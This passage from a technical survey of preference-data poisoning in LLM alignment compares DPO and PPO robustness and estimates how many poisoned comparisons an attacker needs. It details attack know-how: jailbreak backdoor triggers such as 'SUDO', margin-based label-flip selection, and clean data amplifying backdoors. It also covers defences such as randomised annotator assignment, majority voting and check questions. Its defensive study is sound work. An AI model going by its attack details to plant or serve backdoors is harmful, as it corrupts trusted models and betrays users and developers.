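That last figure is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's report that their attack worked at 5% even after clean supervised fine-tuning. The refusal training may explain the difference, since it leaves PPO with few harmful answers to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr's older, weaker assistants had no comparable training.

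PPO's protection depends on that earlier stage being clean. In further runs, the attacker also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 of them, by adding the trigger and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Training afterwards with DPO or PPO on clean comparisons brought the attack's success rate down to nearly zero, so the backdoor seemed to be gone. When 5% of the comparisons were also poisoned, the backdoor returned after PPO in the larger models but not in the smallest. The attack on DPO needed less poisoning in the earlier stage. It reached a 100% success rate with 0.5% of the refusal examples, about 22, and 1% of the comparisons poisoned.

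The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO, with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned. DPO on clean data largely removed a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived PPO. A team with a small set of trusted comparisons might therefore use it for a round of DPO before training on untrusted ones, though the evidence comes from one model.

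### Why the theory favours DPO

Nika and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion mathematically. They assume that the attacker is fully informed and can add any comparison needed, and that the models are very simple. A fixed list of numbers, called features, describes each prompt and answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the language model's probability for an answer is proportional to the exponential of another weighted sum of them.

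Their analysis also adds a penalty of strength λ to the usual training losses. The penalty keeps the reward model's weights near zero and the DPO model's parameters near those of the reference model.

Write d for the distance between the reference model's parameters and those of the attacker's target, n for the number of honest comparisons, and ε for the attacker's tolerance. Let w be reward weights that make the target the best model under the RLHF objective, and ‖w‖ their size. For conversations of a single turn, the poison budgets N satisfy, apart from rounding,

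N(RLHF) ≤ ( λ‖w‖² + 2n‖w‖ ) / 0.28

N(DPO) ≥ λ( d − √ε )² / 0.28 − n.

The first formula gives a number of comparisons that is always enough for the attacker, and the second a number below which no attack can succeed. There is also an upper bound for DPO. With a small tolerance it is roughly

N(DPO) ≤ ( nβ + λ ) · D · ( 3‖θ‖ + ‖θ₀‖ ) / 0.28,

where D is the distance from the model that honest data alone would produce to the target, and θ and θ₀ are the parameters of the target and the reference model. This bound shrinks with β, which fits the finding that a low β makes poisoning easier.

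The number 0.28 comes from the DPO loss. With no honest data, DPO settles where the gradient from the N poisoned comparisons balances the gradient from the penalty. At that point λd² equals N times m / (1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin on each comparison. This fraction has a maximum of about 0.28, at a margin of about 1.28. Comparisons with smaller margins contribute less, and so do those with larger margins, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The attacker therefore needs at least λd² / 0.28 comparisons, and doubling the distance d quadruples this minimum.

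RLHF takes fewer poisoned comparisons to attack than DPO because its second stage magnifies errors in the reward. The best language model for a given reward multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(reward / β), which magnifies any error in the reward by 1/β. If the reward model and the language model use the same features, w is only β times as large as the change the attacker wants in the language model. With λ = 1, β = 0.1, d = 10 and no honest data, DPO requires about 360 poisoned comparisons and RLHF requires 4. In this sense, DPO stays nearer the reference model when the target is far away, because its penalty acts on the language model's full movement, while the penalty in RLHF acts on a reward a tenth of the size.

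Honest data makes the result much weaker. With the 42,537 comparisons in harmless-base and λ = 1, the lower bound for DPO is negative, and so uninformative, unless d exceeds about 109. Under the same assumptions, d would have to be around 8,600 to guarantee that DPO needs more poison than RLHF. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only when the target is distant or the dataset is small, and argue that real targets are often far from the reference model. If λ is zero, as in the ordinary DPO loss, the bound is uninformative at any distance.

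The theory and the experiments also differ on the second stage of RLHF. Nika and colleagues assume that this stage finds the best language model for the reward, but in practice PPO can only reinforce answers that the model happens to write, which limited the jailbreak backdoor. Their result is better read as a warning that a stronger optimizer, or a model that already writes harmful answers occasionally, could remove PPO's advantage.

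Nika and colleagues leave label flips as an open problem. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) starts from the fact that a flip shifts a comparison's gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The amount is fixed because the true and flipped labels pull in opposite directions, with weights that always add up to 1 (0.12 and 0.88 in the earlier example). In Nika and colleagues' simple models, the shift is β times the difference between the two answers' features.

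This helps explain why ranking by margin works so well for the attacker. In such a model, a comparison has a wide margin when the difference in features between its two responses points strongly in the direction that honest training moved the parameters. Flipping its label therefore works most directly against that training.

### Preferring an answer and writing it

PPO can fail to turn a corrupted reward model into corrupted behaviour, and DPO can also fail to turn poisoned comparisons into corrupted behaviour. The clearest measurements are in an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, published in October 2026. The attack tested there aims to make the model volunteer a negative view of artificial intelligence whenever a prompt concerns that topic. In each poisoned comparison, the preferred answer takes this stance and the rejected one gives similar information neutrally.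 The researchers started from public versions of Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B that others had already fine-tuned on Anthropic's data, then ran one pass of DPO with 10% of the comparisons poisoned.

| | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the planted answer is more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI answered negatively, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
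| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

The models learned almost every planted preference but seldom acted on it. The researchers suggest this is because DPO rewards a model only for making one answer more likely relative to the other. Suppose a model would write the planted answer once in a million attempts and the neutral one once in ten thousand. DPO could swap the two probabilities, which would raise the margin by 0.92 at β = 0.1. The model would then be a hundred times as likely to write the planted answer as the neutral one, but it would still write something else in nearly every attempt.

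Part of the gap may exist because the models memorized the training pairs. The preference figures come from those pairs, while the behaviour figures come from new prompts. Measuring margins on new pairs would distinguish between the two explanations. Each figure also comes from a single run.

Jailbreak backdoors crossed this gap much more easily, succeeding completely at a fifth of the poisoning rate in the Qwen3 experiment. Refusing and complying are broad behaviors that a model already has, and a fixed phrase is an easy signal to learn. Teaching a model to volunteer an opinion on a loosely defined topic is harder because the behavior is less established and the topic is a less distinct signal. DPO's weakness to jailbreak triggers therefore does not extend to every attacker's goal.

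Because of this gap, either test alone would have misled a team about Qwen2.5. Checking only which of two stored answers the model finds more probable would have raised a false alarm, or at least an exaggerated one. A low rate of bad behaviour on a few prompts would have hidden the fact that the model had absorbed nearly all the poison.

### Other losses of the same family

Several methods keep DPO's main idea but change the loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) penalizes the squared distance from a fixed margin. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drops the reference model and trains the language model to imitate preferred answers and rank them above rejected ones at the same time.

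In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) tested the universal jailbreak backdoor on DPO and these three methods, and questioned the robustness of all four. The differences between their losses give some reason to expect this. IPO stops increasing the model's preference for the chosen answer once it reaches the fixed margin, which limits overconfidence. But if a comparison at that margin has a flipped label, the error is twice the margin and the gradient is large. ORPO looks the most vulnerable in theory, because its imitation term directly raises the probability of a planted answer, which closes the gap that protected Pythia and Qwen2.5.

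*LLM Hypnosis* compares KTO and DPO directly. It uses KTO for an attack through thumbs-up ratings, then repeats the attack with DPO on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, with similar results. With DPO, the model chose the planted answer in 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers, with no significant loss of general ability. These figures are low partly because the attacker could only write prompts and vote. *PoisonBench* (2024), a test suite for poisoned preference data, compares a wider range of losses, but nothing in these results suggests that a team can avoid the problem by switching from DPO to a related method.

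### What speaks for each option

A separate reward model followed by PPO is, on present evidence, the safer choice for a team whose main worry is a hidden jailbreak phrase. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 experiments, which are the closest to current practice, PPO withstood more than twice the poisoning rate that gave DPO a perfect backdoor. This advantage holds only if the supervised fine-tuning examples come from a source the team trusts, because 90 bad examples at that stage removed much of it.

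RLHF also lets the team train the reward model on the untrusted comparisons but take the prompts for PPO from elsewhere, an option DPO does not offer. Rando and Tramèr's attack relied on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts. With new prompts, the trigger would probably never appear during PPO, so the language model would not learn its effect. The team can also retrain or replace a suspect reward model without discarding everything else.

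However, PPO takes a lot of compute, is difficult to tune, and can amplify the effects of poisoned data. In the *Best-of-Venom* experiments, a different form of reinforcement learning turned occasional praise for a company into near-constant praise when 4.6% of the comparisons were poisoned. In a separate experiment with 10% poisoned, DPO produced the negative view of AI in at most 30% of answers. The two experiments differ too much to support a firm conclusion, but DPO may well be safer against poisoning meant to slant a model's opinions.

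DPO is otherwise most suitable when the comparisons are few and well checked. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that practitioners usually reserve it for good-quality, cleaned data and models that already behave well, because it lacks the smoothing effect of a separate reward model. DPO is also simpler to run, which makes it easier to train several versions and compare them. A team that uses it on data it does not fully trust should keep β high and the number of passes low, although the model will then learn less from the honest labels as well. The team should also plan for an attacker who has seen the whole dataset, especially if it is public. Poisoning a selected 1% of harmless-base takes about 425 comparisons, a quarter of what one busy annotator contributed.

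## Estimating how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs

Most experiments report a poisoning rate, but a team needs to know the number of poisoned comparisons, because annotators and fake accounts supply comparisons one at a time. That number is the rate multiplied by the size of the dataset. In harmless-base, selected poison affected DPO at a rate of 0.5%, or about 212 comparisons, and the effect of random poison persisted through PPO at 5%, or about 2,127. One of the busiest annotators could have supplied 212 comparisons, and two could have supplied 2,127.

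Applying a percentage to another dataset is riskier, partly because studies calculate it from different totals. A rate of 3% in *PoisonBench* means 3% of all 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's training set, or 4,824, more than twice as many as Rando and Tramèr's 5%. The figure also depends on the attacker's goal, the trigger, how the attacker chooses the comparisons, what the attacker knows about the model, and how long the model trains. Some of these factors matter far more than the rate.

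### The same rate in 22 models

*PoisonBench*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, is the broadest comparison so far. Its main attack is meant to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ends with "What do you think?". The researchers poisoned 3% of Anthropic's comparisons by adding this trigger to the prompts and having GPT-4o-mini work the chosen term into the existing preferred answers. They then ran one pass of DPO on each of 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Attack success is the share of triggered prompts on which the model mentions the term, minus the same share for a clean model.

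Averaged over the four names, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9% for Qwen1.5-14B. Model size does not explain the spread. In the Qwen2.5 family, success rose from 8% at half a billion parameters to 78% at 14 billion, then fell to 54% at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67% at 7 billion parameters to 12% at 13 billion. Success also depended on the name. Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump on 86% of triggered prompts and Tesla on only 6%.

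A different trigger can raise that 6%, so the low figure doesn't show that the model resists the attack. The table gives the success rate of the Tesla attack with eight different triggers, still at a 3% poisoning rate.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| "take a nap" | 84.5% | 95.6% |
| "think" | 56.8% | 87.7% |
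| A row of dots | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| "please" | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6% | 64.8% |
| ":)" | 5.1% | 48.3% |

Phrases that do not fit the surrounding text worked best. One likely reason is that honest prompts often contain "please", so honest comparisons keep contradicting the poison, whereas almost nobody ends a question with "SUDO". Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, since the two models differ so much on ":)". Rando and Tramèr found that the trigger's wording hardly mattered, but they measured a reward model's rankings, which are easier to corrupt than a language model's answers. The ranking of the 22 models partly reflects how they respond to one rather weak trigger, so a team should not use it to pick a base model.

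A model's vulnerability can also depend on the attacker's goal. In a second attack, the researchers flipped 5% of the labels (3,098 comparisons) in UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and added the trigger to those prompts. On triggered prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's helpfulness score fell from 64 to about 6, while its honesty score fell only from 72 to 64. The attack with names had an average success of only 18% on the same model.

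Training Yi-1.5-9B, the most resistant model, for five passes instead of one raised the rate at which it mentioned the planted names by less than ten percentage points, and the increase wasn't steady. Llama 2 was much more sensitive to extra passes in Pathmanathan and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, so any estimate should account for the number of passes, but there is no fixed multiplier for it.

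The training stage has a larger effect. When the researchers put the poisoned answers into supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, average success rose from 4% to 86% in Phi-2 and from 43% to 95% in Llama-3-8B. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* similarly found that poisoning 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts before any preference training. An estimate of how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs therefore doesn't apply if the attacker can also poison the fine-tuning examples.

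### Do very small amounts matter?

*PoisonBench* also varies the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fits a line to the results. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, with the trigger "What do you think?", the line is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the share of triggered prompts on which the model mentions Tesla, r is the poisoning rate written as a fraction, and log is the natural logarithm. Solving for f gives these predictions:

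| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | Predicted share mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 161 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 8,040 | 79% |

The paper's own formula hardly supports its conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the share of answers that mention Tesla by about 4.2, so most of the absolute increase comes from the last point and almost none from the first. An attacker with 161 poisoned comparisons would get one extra mention of Tesla in roughly 11,000 answers. With 1,608, the model mentions Tesla four times as often as it would without poison, but still only once in 400 answers. To get a mention in half of all answers to triggered prompts, the attacker would need to poison about 4.7% of the data, or some 7,500 comparisons.

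The conclusion may still be right for other attacks, because the line describes one model, one name and one weak trigger. When the trigger was "SUDO" instead of "What do you think?", 3% was enough for near-complete success, but nobody has published the equivalent curve for "SUDO".

The formula also fails outside a narrow range. It predicts a share above 100% once the rate passes 5.2%, so the true curve must level off. The line for Llama-3-8B and Trump already gives 189% at a rate of 3%, where the model mentioned Trump on about 86% of prompts. For Qwen1.5-14B and Tesla, the line predicts 6.5% at the same rate, a tenth of the measured share, even though the paper reports a nearly perfect fit. The lines still show that success can climb steeply when the rate rises by a few percentage points, so a team that found no effect at 2% in its own tests can't assume that 4% would be safe.

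### Attackers who choose their labels well

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needed among the fewest poisoned comparisons on record. The attacker can only flip labels, uses no trigger, and wants a reward model to favour one particular answer. The attack finds the comparisons whose rejected answers most resemble this target and marks those answers as preferred. On a safety dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, with a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels (roughly 90) was enough for complete success. This means that the target, which a clean reward model had rated the worst answer in the dataset, now outscored the others.

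This was the most extreme case, from a single run, and it depended on the dataset. Many comparisons in that safety dataset contain identical answers, so an attacker could find plenty of near-copies of the target to flip. In simulated robot control, flipping 10% of the labels succeeded only a little over 50% of the time in two of three tasks. In a set of product reviews, the attack succeeded 60–70% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and every time with 5%. A team can check its own data for the safety dataset's weakness by counting duplicate and near-duplicate answers.

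Wu and colleagues also tuned a language model on the poisoned reward model, this time with a randomly chosen target answer. The language model chose the target in 93% of cases when 1% of the labels were false, in 99% when 5% were false, and in under 1% without poison. PPO gave much less protection here than against the jailbreak backdoor, but promoting one stored answer is a much narrower goal than making a model comply with harmful requests on any subject.

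Even a carefully chosen set of flips may include more than the attacker needs. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) start from an existing attack and look for a smaller set of flips that would train the same reward model. This is possible because a simple reward model represents each answer as a list of features. If the dataset has many more comparisons than features, many different patterns of labels lead to the same reward weights, and standard optimization software can find the pattern closest to the original labels. On synthetic data, the method reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

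The researchers applied this method to RankPoison, the attack that makes models write longer answers, with 5% of labels flipped and training by DPO. On Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons, it reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, depending on the model. For Llama 2 7B, the number fell from 8,040 to about 5,640, but the attack also weakened, making answers 87% longer than normal instead of 108%. The reduction was 8–13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons and zero on one of 3,820, which had too few comparisons for the number of features. So the number of flips can be reduced more when the dataset is larger and the model has fewer features, at least when training leaves the features fixed.

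Testing with randomly chosen poison can understate the danger by much more than 30%. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports supervised fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3 8B that, within each setting, varied the choice of poisoned examples but kept the number of examples, the clean data, the trigger and the target behaviour the same. Across three settings, success ranged from 3% to 80%. Nobody has run the same experiment on comparisons, but these results agree with Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that selecting which examples to poison cut the amount of poison needed for DPO to about a quarter.

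RankPoison and the cost-saving method both require the attacker to have the full set of comparisons, and the cost-saving method also requires the reward model's features. In the control tasks, Wu and colleagues gave their attacker only part of the data and found that success declined slowly as that part shrank. In the robot tasks, not knowing the reward model's design made almost no difference. Keeping the dataset private is worthwhile, but it doesn't justify a much higher estimate of how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs.

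### A number below which flips cannot succeed

Experiments show only that a particular amount of poison was enough for an attack to succeed. For label flips against DPO, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also gives an amount too small for any such attack to succeed, under the same simple model that Nika and colleagues used.

Training settles where the gradient of the loss is zero. Let g be the gradient that the honest data would produce if the model already had the parameters the attacker wants. This is the pull of the honest labels back towards honest behaviour, and the flips have to cancel it. Each flip contributes its fixed shift, β times the difference between the two answers' features. If no feature list is longer than 1, that is at most 2β. Therefore

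number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. In an invented example with ‖g‖ = 40 and β = 0.1, each flip can cancel at most 0.2, and the attacker needs at least 200 of them. If the attacker will accept a model that is slightly off target, with an uncancelled gradient of up to 10, the minimum falls to 150.

The attacker reaches this minimum only if every flipped comparison has the largest possible difference in features and all the differences point in exactly the right direction. Real answer pairs do not meet these conditions. If flips were on average a tenth as useful, the attacker would need 2,000 flips. Some targets cannot be reached with any number of flips, and determining which ones is computationally intractable in general.

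Most of β's effect in the formula cancels out, because the part of g that comes from honest comparisons is also multiplied by β. It would therefore be wrong to keep ‖g‖ at 40 while changing β. Doing so would make a smaller β seem to protect the model, which would contradict the experiments.

A team could estimate the bound by deliberately training a poisoned model, using it as the target, and measuring the gradient of the team's clean data at that target. The estimate would apply only to that target, and only as far as the simple model describes a real one. A low estimate is a reason for concern, but a high one gives little reassurance about an attacker who can write new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones.

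### Rate or count

The bound also implies that an attacker needs to flip a certain fraction of the comparisons, rather than a fixed number. The DPO loss in this analysis is a sum over comparisons, so if a team doubles its data with more of the same kind, the pull of the honest labels roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips.

Experiments on other kinds of training suggest the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding poisoned documents to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up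 0.00016% of the training data.

The researchers found the same pattern when they planted a jailbreak trigger in Llama 3.1 8B through supervised fine-tuning. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This is limited evidence about preference data, because the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, and the added clean data was ordinary instructions that have little to do with refusing. In a dataset like harmless-base, nearly all the honest comparisons concern harmful requests.

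Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on preference poisoning had not examined whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons or on their share of the dataset, and no experiment on comparisons seems to have settled this since. Experimenters usually poison increasing shares of the same dataset, so the number and the share rise together. Baumgärtner and colleagues' results weakly suggest that the number matters more. Their attacks succeeded with 2,000 injected comparisons in one dataset (4.6%) and 3,500 in another (only 1%), but the two datasets differed in many other ways.

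Whether an attacker needs more poisoned comparisons as the dataset grows probably depends on the attack. Additional honest data counteracts attempts to make the model less safe in general or its answers longer everywhere. If the attack uses a rare trigger, additional honest data lowers the poisoning rate but doesn't contradict the poisoned comparisons. For hidden jailbreak phrases, it is safer to assume that the number needed stays the same as the dataset grows.

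### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean data may even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, using prompts that all mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but models with the same starting point can pick up each other's behaviors from such data. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned examples never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, generated without the German instruction from prompts with a different name or no name, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

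Neither longer training nor the amount of poison explains the result. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data gave at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data removes an ambiguity. In the poisoned set, the name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to attribute the habit to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not responsible, so the model connects the habit to the name. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the habit that the trigger calls up is

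L = 1 / ( 1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n) ).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how difficult it is for training to link the habit to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With 500 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 25%, however much clean data there is.

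The experiments show a similar minimum. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the habit. Once the poisoning rate was so low that a typical training batch contained less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the effect again.

These results come from small models and supervised fine-tuning, mostly with poison that shows no visible sign of the planted behaviour. Blatant poison often works without any clean data. Still, preference datasets supply the contrast that helped here, because they contain many honestly labeled prompts of the same kind without the trigger. A team that tests a suspect vendor's batch by training on it alone could therefore find no backdoor, then create one by mixing the batch with its other data.

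### A budget for one's own dataset

Nobody knows whether the rate or the count carries over, so a team can estimate the number of poisoned comparisons under each assumption and plan for the smaller number. The table gives both estimates for a hypothetical dataset of 200,000 comparisons.

| Attack | Published rate | Count in that study | Same rate in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak trigger, DPO, selected poison | 0.5% | 212 | 1,000 |
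| Jailbreak trigger, PPO, random poison | 5% | 2,127 | 10,000 |
| Naming a company or topic, DPO | 3% | 4,824 | 6,000 |
| Promoting one stored answer, reward model only | 0.3% | 90 | 600 |

Suppose the team lets each annotator label at most 500 comparisons. If it trains with DPO and worries about a jailbreak trigger, the cautious estimate is that an attacker needs 212 poisoned comparisons, which one annotator could supply. With PPO, the attacker would need five accounts if the number of poisoned comparisons carries over from the study, or 20 if the percentage does. For a dataset smaller than the study's, the percentage gives the lower estimate. For example, 0.5% of 10,000 comparisons is 50.

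If a published figure for DPO comes from randomly chosen poison and the attacker could read the whole dataset, it is reasonable to divide the figure by four. There is no comparable factor for PPO. The table's figures also depend on the triggers and models used in the original experiments, and the results for "SUDO" show how inaccurate estimates based on them can be.

A team with enough computing power can get a better estimate by poisoning a copy of its own data. It should use a conspicuous trigger, select the comparisons to poison by margin as well as at random, and leave the rest of the data in place. Repeating the test with half the honest comparisons and the same number of poisoned ones would show whether the proportion or the number of poisoned comparisons matters for that team's data, which no published experiment can establish.

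## Collecting comparisons: repeated labels, check questions and annotator scores

One or two busy annotators can supply enough false labels to create a jailbreak backdoor if all their labels go straight into the training set. A team can greatly reduce their influence by changing how it collects labels, without first identifying them.

### One person writes, others rank

An annotator who both writes a prompt and ranks its answers can add a trigger phrase and give the same comparison a false label. Rando and Tramèr proposed assigning the two jobs to different annotators. They noted that Anthropic had not explored this because using one annotator per prompt already gave good results.

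After the split, an attacker can still add a trigger to harmful prompts, but another annotator picks the better answer. An honest annotator will usually pick the safe one, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Suppose attackers make up 5% of the annotators and write 5% of the prompts in harmless-base, which is 2,127 prompts, and add the trigger to all of them. If the team sends each prompt to one randomly chosen annotator, only about 106 of the 2,127 will go to a fellow attacker who recognizes the trigger.

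The assignment has to be random. If annotators choose their own tasks from an open list, attackers can search for the trigger and claim every prompt that contains it, which brings the count back to 2,127.

Having one person write the prompts and others label the answers is awkward in multi-turn conversations, because the next prompt depends on which answer was chosen. The team can let the writer choose the answer that continues the conversation and collect the training label from other people later.

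### Several labels for each comparison

The team can also ask three randomly chosen annotators to rank each pair and keep the majority's choice. If attackers make up a share a of annotators, they hold at least two of the three votes with probability 3a²(1 − a) + a³. For a = 5% this is 0.7%, or about 15 of the attackers' 2,127 prompts.

Honest mistakes do more damage than that. If honest annotators pick the wrong answer 25% of the time, two of them will agree on 62.5% of comparisons. This is close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues measured, so the assumption is realistic. At that error rate, a randomly chosen annotator gives a wrong label on a triggered prompt with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29%.

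| People ranking each pair | Triggered prompts where attackers hold a majority | Triggered prompts with a wrong final label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% (106) | 29% (612) |
| 3 | 0.7% (15) | 20% (426) |
| 5 | 0.1% (2) | 15% (313) |

With three people, 426 triggered comparisons still favour the harmful answer. That is more than the 212 that harmed DPO, but here another 1,701 comparisons with the same phrase are labelled correctly. The majority label would be wrong on 16% of prompts even without attackers. A reward model fitted to these labels would favour the safe answer by a margin of about 1.4 when the trigger is present and 1.7 when it is absent, so the trigger would weaken the preference slightly without reversing it.

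The calculation assumes that honest annotators make their mistakes independently. If many of them misread the instructions in the same way, extra votes won't correct the error. Three labels cost three times as much as one. A team with a fixed budget might therefore repeat labels only for requests that a safe model should refuse, because those are the requests where a jailbreak trigger does its harm.

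### Why preferences are hard to check

Unlike an image label, a comparison often has no correct answer to check against, because careful people prefer different answers. Developers have disagreed about how to handle annotators whose choices differ from the rest. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI filtered its workers by agreement, whereas Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as cost-effective as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. But other annotators can outvote a dishonest one only when several people judge the same pair, and in harmless-base only one person judged each pair.

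Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much checking an annotator requires. In their model, an annotator gives a considered label on a share e of the items and flips a coin on the rest. An expert relabels some of the items, and the two agree with probability

½ + c·e/2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p′ − ½).

Here p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and p′ is the expert's probability of preferring it. If both are 75% on every item, c is 0.25, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees 60% of the time, and one who always guesses agrees 50% of the time. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, it takes about 170 checks to distinguish the careful annotator from the one who always guesses, and about 4,100 to distinguish them from the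 one who guesses on a fifth of the items.

The researchers also calculated the minimum number of checks any method would need, even if it knew how the whole population would vote. For three of four real preference datasets, the minimum was 100 to 500 per annotator. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If annotators produce 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of their work, and the company might as well hire the expert to do the labelling.

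### Check questions and repeated items

A cheaper method is to mix in questions whose answers the team already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like the ordinary ones. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, then suggest that experts review the selection. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty.

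In a trial with 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific, these questions separated good annotators from poor ones better than obvious attention tests such as "Please select the first option". The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, since annotators can learn to recognize a small set.

The selected pairs are also the ones some attackers most want to flip, because the pairs a reward model predicts with the most confidence have wide margins, and flipping wide-margin pairs is especially damaging under DPO. An annotator who flips such labels to make a model less safe in general would therefore often fail these checks.

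Another option is to show annotators some items twice. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, the two labels match with probability ½ + e(1 − δ)/2, where δ/2 is how often a careful person changes their mind. If careful people change their minds on 1% of repeats, about 50 repeated items are enough to identify someone who guesses on a fifth of the work, compared with 4,100 expert checks. If they change their minds on 15%, it takes about 330 repeated items.

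The higher figure may be closer to the truth for contested questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined existing datasets in which people score answers or prompts on a scale of about 100 points. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same person rated two wordings of the same harmful request, the harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

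Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which would expose an annotator who always guesses but few of those who guess occasionally.

Repeated items reveal carelessness, and Liu, Wang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume annotators have bad intentions. An attacker who follows a fixed rule gives the same false label both times and so gets a perfect score for consistency.

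### What pay can achieve

Companies can tie pay to these checks. A common contract adds a bonus to the base pay if the annotator passes enough checks. Another makes pay proportional to the share of checks passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared each contract with an ideal one in which the company could observe effort directly. With n checks, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to a bit under half with a bonus and to a quarter with proportional pay.

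The bonus does worse because annotators can adjust their effort in small steps. As the checks become more precise, annotators can reduce their effort until they are only just above the threshold. Proportional pay rewards each improvement, and no other form of contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate. These results assume that annotators dislike financial risk and care only about pay and effort.

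An attacker has another motive, so a bonus won't make them label honestly. The bonus can still weaken their attack by making the other annotators more careful. If honest annotators erred 15% of the time instead of 25%, three votes would give the wrong label on 10% of the triggered prompts in the earlier example, half as many as before.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When several people label the same items, a team can estimate each person's reliability from their agreement, without an answer key. The classic Dawid-Skene method does this for questions with one right answer. Crowd-BT extends it to pairwise comparisons by combining it with the Bradley-Terry model, as *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) explains. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still uses Crowd-BT as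 a baseline.

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, give the formula. Annotator k prefers answer A to answer B with probability

q · σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − q) · σ(s_B − s_A),

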